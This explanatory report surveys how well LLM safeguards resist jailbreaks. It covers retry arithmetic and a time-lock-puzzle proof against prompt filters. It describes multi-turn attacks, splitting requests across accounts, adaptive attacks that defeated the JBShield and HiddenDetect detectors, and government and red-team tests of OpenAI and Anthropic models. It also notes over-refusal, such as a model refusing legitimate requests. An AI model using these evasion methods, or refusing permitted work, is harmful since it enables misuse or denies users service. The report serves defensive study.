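OpenAI argues that a single successful jailbreak gains an attacker little, because serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If an attacker needs a fresh jailbreak at each of 50 turns, and each one works 80% of the time, the chance that all 50 work is 0.8^50, or about 0.001%. OpenAI reasons similarly about biology. It expects an attacker to need repeated help with problems specific to their project, so frequent refusals or bans would slow them down.

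The figure of 0.001% holds only if the first failure ends the project. An attacker who can retry a failed turn needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts per turn on average, or about 63 attempts for all 50 turns. OpenAI's system card says the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the number of turns, but if the attacker can retry without penalty, it grows only in proportion to that number. The system card's argument is much stronger if failures have lasting consequences, such as suspension, or if jailbreaks rarely work. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 50 turns would take about 10,000 attempts, which would be hard to hide.

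The argument also fails against a universal jailbreak, because the attacker has to find it only once and a technique that worked on one turn is likely to work on the next. If it works on 99% of turns, the chance of 50 successes in a row is about 61%, even without retries.

A universal jailbreak also doesn't necessarily make the model much less capable. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of tasks in the CyberGym hacking benchmark under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, and 83.6% without the jailbreak. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so it tries to make them slow and expensive to find.

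### Filters that understand less than the model

Filters have to use little compute, so they are usually much smaller than the models they protect. A large model may be able to decode a cipher, follow a rare language or piece together a question split into parts when a small filter can't. Attackers look for disguises like these, which hide a request from the filter but still let the model understand it.

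The first version of Bayoumi and colleagues' defence had a related problem. To avoid affecting ordinary users, they applied the protection only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these produced 73% of the successful attacks on that design. Cleared requests were therefore about four times as likely as flagged ones to lead to a successful attack.

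Bayoumi and colleagues removed this gate and protected every request. On a set of safe but alarming-sounding prompts, the rate of wrong refusals rose from 9.6% for the undefended model to 19.6% for the final version on Qwen, and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Most of these mistakes came from the instructions added to the prompt, not from the check on the answer.

On Qwen, the instructions alone would have reduced the success rate of the fixed prompts from 34.0% to 18.3%, and the check reduced it further to 9.7%. Persistent attackers still succeeded on 45% of requests, even though the model that reviewed each answer was the same one that had written it. A filter as capable as the model can therefore still fail if it doesn't recognise the harm in what it reads.

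Activation probes and exchange classifiers can also narrow the gap, because they have more to go on than the prompt.

### A proof that some prompts can't be filtered

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that uses sufficiently little compute can work by checking prompts alone. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

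In the classic puzzle, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. The result is:

*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Here *n* is the product of two primes, *p* and *q*. Anyone who doesn't know the primes is thought to have no faster method than doing the *t* squarings one after another. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can first reduce the exponent 2^*t* to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

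Suppose *n* = 33, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The slow method takes ten squarings and ends at 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and divide 2^10 = 1,024 by it. The remainder is 4, so they get the same answer directly from 2^4 = 16. The difference in effort becomes enormous when *n* and *t* are very large.

The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request:

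1. The attacker encrypts the request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts normally uses random bits to choose its words. The attacker gives it these bits instead, and it writes a prompt that looks like any other.
3. The model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.
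4. The filter can also recover the bits, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

A filter could still block every prompt, so the theorem also assumes that it lets harmless prompts through. The result's practical importance depends on the theorem's other premises.

| Premise | How it compares with commercial services |
|---|---|
| The filter runs much faster than the model | True of cheap first-stage checks, less so of the larger models used for second-stage review |
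| The filter can't use the model's internals | True of text classifiers, but not of activation probes |
| Time-lock puzzles exist | A standard assumption in cryptography, though unproven |
| The model decodes and obeys the hidden request | True of the model constructed for the proof |

The last premise is the furthest from practice. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they constructed may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain in which an attacker stole over $60 million.

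The theorem shows that such models can exist, so no general method of filtering prompts outside the model with little compute can be guaranteed to work for every model. It doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude is such a model, and it gives no estimate of how many real attacks a filter will miss. It also applies only to filtering prompts, so if the model answers the hidden request in plain language, a classifier that reads the answer can still block it.

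Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filtering answers, which holds even if the filter uses more computing power than the model. The theorem assumes, however, that neither the filter nor the model can directly measure how harmful an answer is. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise. Working attack code is often closer to that easier case, although a security tester may have a legitimate use for the same code.

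### Harmful projects in harmless parts

A filter can interpret a request correctly and still miss an attack because the request leaves out relevant information. An attacker might split a project across conversations, or put the revealing details in a file that the filter never checks. Each request may be harmless by itself, so interpreting single requests more accurately wouldn't necessarily help.

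Splitting a request over several turns can get it past filters, even within one conversation. Xu and colleagues tested five defences against 13 attacks on two small open-weight models. The most effective defence, a filter that reads the model's internal activity, blocked all or nearly all of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded for most of the attacks. But for ActorBreaker, an attack that builds up context over several turns, it blocked only 32% of such attempts on one model and 46% on the other. Llama Guard blocked 21% and 52%, respectively.

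Such attacks may be strong partly because developers' safety training data consists mostly of short, single exchanges. Newer models resist jailbreaks much better overall. The average success rate across the 13 attacks fell from 59% against GPT-3.5-Turbo to 17% against OpenAI's later o1-mini. However, ActorBreaker still succeeded 53% of the time against o1-mini.

Training on longer conversations should help, although the probe Google selected still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks. Providers can also connect several conversations by reviewing the account. OpenAI may act against an account if its dual-use requests escalate towards harm, even if it would otherwise allow them.

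Account review fails when the attacker divides the work between accounts. If a provider reviews any account that makes ten suspicious requests, an attacker can avoid review by making nine on each of five accounts. The provider may be able to link the accounts through payment details or similar prompts, but if the attacker uses several companies' models, no single company has all the requests.

### Detectors trained on old attacks

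Attackers also change their methods over time, so a detector trained on last year's jailbreaks gradually becomes less useful. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted prompts that others could reuse by filling in their own harmful question, and voted on which ones worked.

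A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining a detector every week on new prompts, using its own earlier classifications as labels, reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of ordinary prompts flagged. Nobody had to label any prompts after the first month.

This works only while attacks change gradually. The detector may label a completely new kind of attack harmless and then train on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that removes the question from a suspected jailbreak, attaches the remaining text to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. This system missed more attacks overall but found some new, computer-generated ones that the first had missed. They suggest using it to alert human analysts.

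The study covered reusable, single-turn prompts whose writers weren't trying to evade this detector, so it measures how quickly jailbreaks change when nobody is targeting the filter. The increase of about five percentage points over nine months is small compared with what a few deliberate retries can achieve.

### Models that search for jailbreaks

Adapting a prompt used to take a person's time and ingenuity, but language models can now do much of the work. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an AI coding agent that writes programs for generating attacks instead of writing individual prompts. Three other models judge the results, and the agent uses their feedback to form a theory of why an attack worked or failed, then revises its program. The agent needs only ordinary API access to the target model and no training of its own.

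Automated search sometimes produces familiar kinds of attack. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) reports that the prompts its method finds often use expert and educational roles, much like the personas that people invent. A classifier that has learned to detect personas in general, rather than particular phrases, may therefore recognise some of these prompts.

The search can also take little time and hardware. In Bayoumi and colleagues' experiments, attacking one request took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The targets were small models running on the researchers' own computers, so there was no account to suspend and no charge per query.

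Providers can run the same kind of search before release, with full knowledge of their own safeguards, and fix the weaknesses they find. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and has trained a model called GPT-Red to discover new attack strategies, mainly for prompt injection. But an attacker needs only one weakness that the provider missed or failed to fix.

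A provider also benefits when attackers have to search for working prompts on its own service, where it can count failed attempts. When Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had got past a defended Qwen and replayed them once against Llama with the same defence, only 7% worked. But poor transfer between models isn't dependable protection. Xu and colleagues found that some methods produced prompts that succeeded more often on a new model than on the one they were written for, probably because the new model had weaker safeguards.

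### A detector that looked strong

It is hard to know whether a defence resists adaptive attacks until someone seriously tries to break it. One example is JBShield, which detects jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. It scores how strongly a prompt resembles harmful requests and, separately, how strongly it resembles known jailbreaks, and flags the prompt only if both scores are high.

JBShield's developers reported that no attacks succeeded in a test on the open-weight model Llama-3-8B, even attacks meant to evade the detector. Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield* that the developers gave few details of how they had adapted the attacks. Derya and Sunar designed their own adapted attacks, using software that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request.

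When Derya and Sunar searched only for strings that made the model less likely to refuse, JBShield caught nearly all of them. At best, 6.1% of the strings both produced a harmful answer and escaped detection. They then searched for strings that would also lower JBShield's harmfulness score, and the success rate rose to 53.4%. The search had found candidate strings for 88 of 100 requests, and the attack succeeded on 47 of those.

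JBShield correctly gave every one of these strings a high jailbreak score, but its rule required both scores to be high, so lowering the other one was enough to avoid detection. Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of examples didn't fix this. JBShield can also adjust the model's internal activity to make refusal more likely, but 30.7% of the strings still succeeded with this switched on.

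Derya and Sunar built a replacement that takes 15 measurements, one at each of three model layers for each of the last five tokens. It flags a prompt whose measurements differ from those of both ordinary harmless requests and plain harmful ones, which the model should refuse anyway. An attacker must now avoid both refusal and detection, but changing the internal activity enough to prevent a refusal tends to make the measurements unusual. The best attack they designed against it succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as many search steps.

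The replacement has serious weaknesses too. Its threshold was set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, far too many for a general chat service. It caught only 58% of attacks from PAIR, which uses a language model to write fluent prompts, while JBShield caught 77%. Derya and Sunar tested it on only one small model.

Other detectors of this kind have failed in much the same way. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked HiddenDetect, which measures how closely a model's internal activity resembles its activity during a refusal. When they designed the attack to evade this measurement, detection fell almost to zero. Depending on the model, 78% to 90% of attempts both jailbroke it and escaped detection. The researchers' own detector, which follows how a prompt's internal representation changes from layer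 to layer, still caught 85% of attacks designed to evade it.

In both studies, the attackers could see the model's parameters and every detail of the detector. Outsiders attacking a commercial service can't, so these success rates don't apply to Claude or ChatGPT. But security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows a defence's design, because a defence that works only while its design is secret may fail when someone leaks it or infers it from the service's behaviour.

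### Why research on defences lags behind

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted existing attack methods to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

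One of the defences, RPO, adds to the prompt a safety instruction that its developers optimised against known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used a language model that learned from its successes and failures to write new prompts, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario, including those where a fixed set of attacks had failed completely.

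Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They also tested each defence in isolation. Their results are strong evidence against relying on fixed test sets, but they don't show how long a commercial service that combines several layers of defence and suspends accounts would resist attack.

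Better testing would help, but there is also less research on defences than on attacks. Xu and colleagues' survey compares 34 attack methods with 20 defences. Many of the defences require retraining, which developers have to repeat for each new model. Others add delays or extra computation to every request. Unlike a defence, an attack doesn't have to be affordable to run for millions of users or preserve the quality of ordinary answers.

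The survey also found that 20 of 28 earlier studies judged attacks by their success rate alone. A defence that makes the model give safe but useless answers scores very well on that measure. Success rates on fixed prompts can also make the weaker defence look better. Bayoumi and colleagues compared two simple defences on Llama, one that reminds the model of its safety rules and one that marks the user's message as data. The fixed prompts succeeded 8.0% of the time against the reminder and 7.0% against the marking, a negligible difference. When the attacker had ten attempts, the rates were 16.3% against the reminder and 31.3% against the marking.

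## How deployed defences have performed in tests

The same model can look very weak in one test and very strong in another, depending on the test method. OpenAI's biology figures below are an example. Each is the share of prompts that the model refused or otherwise handled safely.

| Test prompts | What the test covered | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks seeking high-risk biology help | Model alone | 5.8% | 97.3% |
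| Requests for severely harmful biology help | Model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Requests SecureBio had marked for refusal | Model with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |

For the jailbreak test, OpenAI had other models write prompts meant to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was likely to do badly. The severe requests came from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use. Astra scored lowest on SecureBio's test, the only one that included the model's other safeguards. Those safeguards can hardly have made it refuse less, so SecureBio's requests were probably harder to recognise, or included some that OpenAI doesn't try to block. According to OpenAI, SecureBio had noted when it assessed Sol that the answers the model did give varied in risk.

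Tests also differ in who attacks, what they know and what counts as success. Authorised testers may see why a filter blocked them, which a criminal can't, and usually don't risk losing their accounts. But they often have only days or weeks, while a criminal can take longer. Success might mean getting one prohibited answer, getting answers to a range of prohibited questions, or completing a hacking task of several hundred steps. A jailbreak that gets a single answer within an hour may never get the model to complete a whole attack.

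If one company reports that its model refused 95% of a fixed set of prompts, and another reports that experts needed ten hours to find a universal jailbreak, the figures don't show which service is safer. The 5% of prompts that worked might all be useless for a longer project, and the same experts might have jailbroken the first company's model in ten minutes.

### GPT-5.6 and the jailbreaks found in every round

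OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The search combined several methods, including reinforcement learning, which rewards an attacking model for its successes.

OpenAI tried the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, and counted how many tasks an attacker could finish while getting past every safeguard over hundreds of steps. Early in the testing, the jailbroken model solved 10% of the tasks with the safeguards on and 83% with blocking switched off. An attacker who can choose among many targets could still do a lot with a 10% success rate. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, this jailbreak solved none of the tasks.

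That result applies to one attack, which OpenAI already had when it made the repairs. People outside the company kept finding others. Four private red-teaming organisations tested the system for over a month from June 3, 2026. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, but does not say how many universal jailbreaks they found.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested an OpenAI system for jailbreaks over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system between rounds using AISI's reports. In every round before launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity. Some allowed the model to complete long tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks often took only hours to develop and didn't appear to make the model worse at public hacking benchmarks.

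AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the safety reasoner's chain of thought (the written reasoning behind its decisions), and it saw the classifiers' labels in real time. An outside attacker, such as a criminal group, would have to infer all this from refusals, so it would probably need more than a few hours to get past the defences.

AISI found jailbreaks in every round, which suggests that OpenAI's repairs did not remove the underlying weakness. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

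### GPT-6 Astra's stronger refusals

OpenAI tested its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, with the model's own refusals as the only safeguard. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted.

| Subject of the jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
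| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |

In cybersecurity, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI highlighted this result before the launch, although cybersecurity was Astra's weakest category in the test. The same category was GPT-5.6 Sol's strongest, so the order of difficulty varies between models.

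The comparison favours the newer models because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat older ones. Two equally robust models might each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. If a tester collects 100 prompts that beat the first model and tries them on the second, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI's prompts didn't all beat its older models, so the bias is smaller than in this example, but it may account for some of the improvement.

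Astra had also trained against some of the same attackers. To test whether its resistance carried over to others, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker it had kept out of training. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts overall, so it must have refused at least 83% of those from the unfamiliar attacker, even if it refused every one from the familiar attackers. Its resistance therefore extends beyond the attackers it trained on, at least to other automated attackers writing single prompts.

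OpenAI's multi-turn test, in which automated attackers adapt during a conversation, is closer to what a persistent person would do. These attackers differ considerably from those OpenAI used in training. The model fails if any attempt succeeds, so its score depends on how many attempts the attacker is allowed. If an attacker first succeeds on the seventh attempt, the model passes when five attempts are allowed and fails when ten are. A comparison between two models is therefore fair only when both face the same attackers with the same number of attempts.

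Astra did better than earlier models on this test, and so did the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on both jailbreak tests, and OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests, including legitimate ones.

OpenAI also tested Astra together with its other safeguards. It replayed cybersecurity jailbreaks from earlier testing and measured the results with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Neither the old jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a successful exploit. Searches for new techniques, however, found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development. OpenAI added mitigations and was still testing them against adapted attacks when it published the results.

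One part of this search used about 200,000 A100-equivalent hours, excluding the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less thoroughly than it had for GPT-5.6.

Four private organisations tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, a better result than GPT-5.6's. Different criteria may explain part of the difference. For GPT-5.6, an attack passed the initial screening if it produced prohibited output on several examples. For Astra, the initial cybersecurity screening used part of ExploitBench, which is harder for an attacker to pass. AISI's team had defeated every version of GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards it tested, but OpenAI describes no AISI round in its account of Astra's jailbreak testing, so the two models' results against that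 team can't be compared.

Astra also has to resist jailbreaks better than its predecessor to keep the risk the same, because a jailbreak that gave an attacker full use of Astra would be much more useful than one that did the same for GPT-5.6. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. In a supervised test, it found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack from them in 29 hours, then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

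### The search for a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable

Anthropic's Fable models rely more visibly on separate classifiers. When Anthropic ran hacking evaluations on Fable 5 with these classifiers on, the model made no progress. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards, so the test showed only that the classifiers recognised plain requests for hacking help.

An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of them. The partner judged the model's safeguards against harmful hacking requests the most robust of any it had tested.

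Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could restart or go back whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. One of them, Opus 4.6, had no classifiers blocking hacking requests, so outperforming it was easy. Most of the tasks were simple, and some were no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of its production system by the launch in June 2026.

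An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If participants found such jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one per 300 hours, they would have had only about a 4% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours (e^(−1,000/300)). At one per 1,000 hours, the chance would be about 37%. The bounty is therefore good evidence that people like its participants can't find a universal jailbreak in a few weeks of full-time work, but weak evidence that a team couldn't find one in half a year.

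AISI made faster progress. It tested the launch version and within a few hours had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to the trade publication SC Media. After about two days, it had extended the method to malicious tasks in which the model used tools over several steps. It didn't get the model to complete a long attack. AISI described the results as interim, from a compressed testing period, and warned that the time taken did not measure the safeguards' "relative robustness". It had needed to adapt its methods substantially to a new kind of test.

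Anthropic described AISI's result as progress towards a universal jailbreak. At launch, it said that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks". Three days later, when the US government ordered it to suspend foreign access to the model, Anthropic dropped that qualification and said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It said that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own teams had by then done thousands of hours of testing in total. Whether the broader statement is right depends on how much a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal. AISI's method worked for more than one kind of question, but it hadn't yet supported the long tasks that make hacking with a model most dangerous.

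Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak on June 30, when it announced Fable 5's return. The disputed method that led to the suspension had come from Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the company blocked that method and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published no figures from those tests.

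SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers an attacker's claim on social media to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release. The attacker, who uses the name Pliny the Liberator, said he had got past the safeguards with prompts involving several agents, and published what he described as the model's internal instructions, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic denied that his examples proved a real jailbreak of its core safeguards and didn't confirm that the instructions were authentic. Even authentic instructions would be little evidence that he had bypassed the safeguards on hacking or weapons, because Anthropic publishes such instructions itself and doesn't try to stop users from extracting them.

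Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, released in September. Critical is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, so the statement doesn't rule out a jailbreak of high severity. It doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak either, because ratings also depend on how easily attackers could obtain a technique and turn it into an attack. A jailbreak that worked on many tasks could rate below critical if it took great skill to use and its finder kept it confidential.

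Anthropic tested the same model without Fable's added safeguards and got mixed results. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. It also accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify more readily than Opus 5 did, which matters because criminals often make such claims. Fable 5.1's resistance to misuse therefore probably depends heavily on its classifiers.

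None of these results shows how well Fable 5.2 resists jailbreaks, because a more capable model may be able to interpret disguised requests that its predecessor couldn't, and Anthropic changes its safeguards between versions.

### How long an expert needs

AISI has tested several companies' systems and often records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers about two years of testing from late 2023, AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

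The time needed to find a jailbreak has risen sharply in some cases. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, for jailbreaks that would get help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

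In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies described this progress as uneven. His team at AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. A user may therefore post a quick jailbreak of a model whose provider correctly reports strong protection against bioweapons. Across different providers' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

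Much of the difference comes from where companies have invested. Several have added classifiers and extra training for biology, and these may do nothing for other subjects. Biology may also be easier to protect than hacking because fewer legitimate users need the information that a filter blocks. More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

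AISI's later results for cybersecurity show how much the times leave out:

| System | Subject | Expert time | What the jailbreak achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes | Universal, using a known weakness |
| System released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours | Universal, using a new technique |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours | Universal, including multi-turn work with tools |
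| GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours | Universal in every round, including long tasks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cybersecurity | A few hours | Single questions |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cybersecurity | About 2 days | Several steps with tools, but no complete long attack |

A jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cybersecurity query that OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* adds that OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) from verifying that the changes worked.

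The table doesn't show which model is hardest to jailbreak, because the testers' access, methods and time differed. AISI also warned against using its Fable 5 times for such comparisons. Fable 5 may still be the hardest, since AISI spent two days on it without completing a long attack, but had universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's models within hours.

Davies acknowledges that time is a rough measure even for one team. The ten-minute result depended on someone having already published a suitable attack. AISI's methods also keep improving. If its experts work twice as fast as they did a year ago, a jailbreak that takes them seven hours today would have taken them 14 hours then, so an unchanged time would hide an improvement in the defence. Davies expects attacks to keep getting more sophisticated and thinks developers are still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

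A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to find may take the next person only minutes to use once it is published. The 40-fold increase is also based on how often the model complied. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't measure whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### Cisco's five-turn conversations

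In July 2026, researchers at Cisco reported getting information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). They used a multi-turn attack, gradually steering each conversation around the model's restrictions instead of asking for prohibited information at the start. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely.

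Cisco and AISI may have measured different things, which could explain why Cisco's result seems to contradict AISI's finding that biology is among the best-defended subjects. AISI timed how long it took to find a technique that works across a range of harmful requests. Cisco's researchers steered individual conversations towards information about biological weapons, which can range from the history of a pathogen to instructions for growing it. Providers deliberately leave some of this information unblocked, as Anthropic did with widely available facts when it protected Claude Opus 4.

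The 88% is the highest rate in the test, not an average for the three services. Its importance depends on how the researchers graded the answers, and on whether they used the public chat products or an interface with fewer safeguards. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits when customers doubt the protections built into chat models. Still, its result fits the other evidence that safeguards often miss attacks spread over several turns.

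## Setting the threshold between missed attacks and blocked users

A provider that refused every question about biology would face little risk from bioweapons jailbreaks. Anthropic came close to doing this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, then spent weeks narrowing the block. How far it could safely narrow it depended on how well its classifier told harmful requests from harmless ones.

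### One score and two kinds of error

Where a provider sets a classifier's threshold decides which mistakes the filter makes. The scores below are invented.

| Request | Harmful? | Weaker classifier | Better classifier |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| What is protein? | No | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| How does a virus enter a cell? | No | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| How do I grow this virus for a vaccine? | No | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A weapons request disguised as coursework | Yes | 0.40 | 0.75 |
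| A plain weapons request | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the weaker classifier and a threshold of 0.6, the provider blocks the vaccine question and misses the disguised request. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches the disguised request but also blocks the question about how a virus enters a cell. Raising it to 0.8 lets all the harmless questions through but still misses the disguised request. No threshold sorts all five correctly, because the disguised request scores lower than two of the harmless ones. The better classifier scores both harmful requests above all the harmless ones, and a threshold of 0.6 separates the two groups.

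### Rare attacks in ten million requests

On a real service, harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so a small change in the false positive rate affects many people. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then:

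precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

The table applies this to three filters. The 0.05% in the top row is close to the share of production traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system refused.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High threshold: 80% recall, 0.05% false positives | 800 | about 5,000 | 14% |
| Low threshold: 95% recall, 1% false positives | 950 | about 100,000 | 1% |
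| Better classifier: 90% recall, 0.01% false positives | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 150 more harmful requests and flags about 95,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 633 for each additional harmful request caught. If *M* is the harm from missing a harmful request and *B* is the harm from blocking a harmless one, the move is worthwhile only if *M* is more than 633 times *B*.

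In biology it might be. A successful weapons project could kill a great many people, although very few harmful requests would lead to one. Fallback also makes *B* smaller than outright refusal would. A provider can therefore have good reason to choose a threshold at which nearly all its flags are wrong. But nobody can measure *M* with any confidence, and the people who bear *B* don't choose the threshold.

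One classifier could produce roughly the first two rows of the table at different thresholds. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a bell curve of the same width, with averages about 4.1 standard deviations apart. The classifier then has 80% recall at a false positive rate of 0.05%, and about 96% at a rate of 1%. If better training widened the gap to 5 standard deviations, the provider could reach the third row's 90% recall and 0.01% false positive rate, improving on the high threshold in both respects.

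Real scores are less tidy, and attackers can keep rewording a harmful request until it scores low enough to pass. A classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests well on ordinary traffic may therefore do much worse under attack.

### The safety margin

Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets its blocking threshold below the point where requests become ambiguous. This safety margin, which a perfect classifier would not need, also blocks some probably harmless requests. Anthropic says a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through.

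The margin also gives some protection against disguised requests. Suppose ambiguous requests begin at a score of 0.6 and Anthropic sets the threshold at 0.4. If a disguise lowers a harmful request's score from 0.8 to 0.5, the classifier still blocks it. With no margin, the threshold would be 0.6 and the request would get through.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In biology, the company had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related requests. At the launch, it said it was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want the model's help and the model had become better at practical science. For example, the model was more accurate than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy researchers need such predictions, but someone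 designing a dangerous virus might need them too.

Anthropic judged that the underlying model couldn't replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon. It said this was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team. This raised *M* in the calculation above. The company was also in a hurry, and a broad classifier takes less time to build than a precise one.

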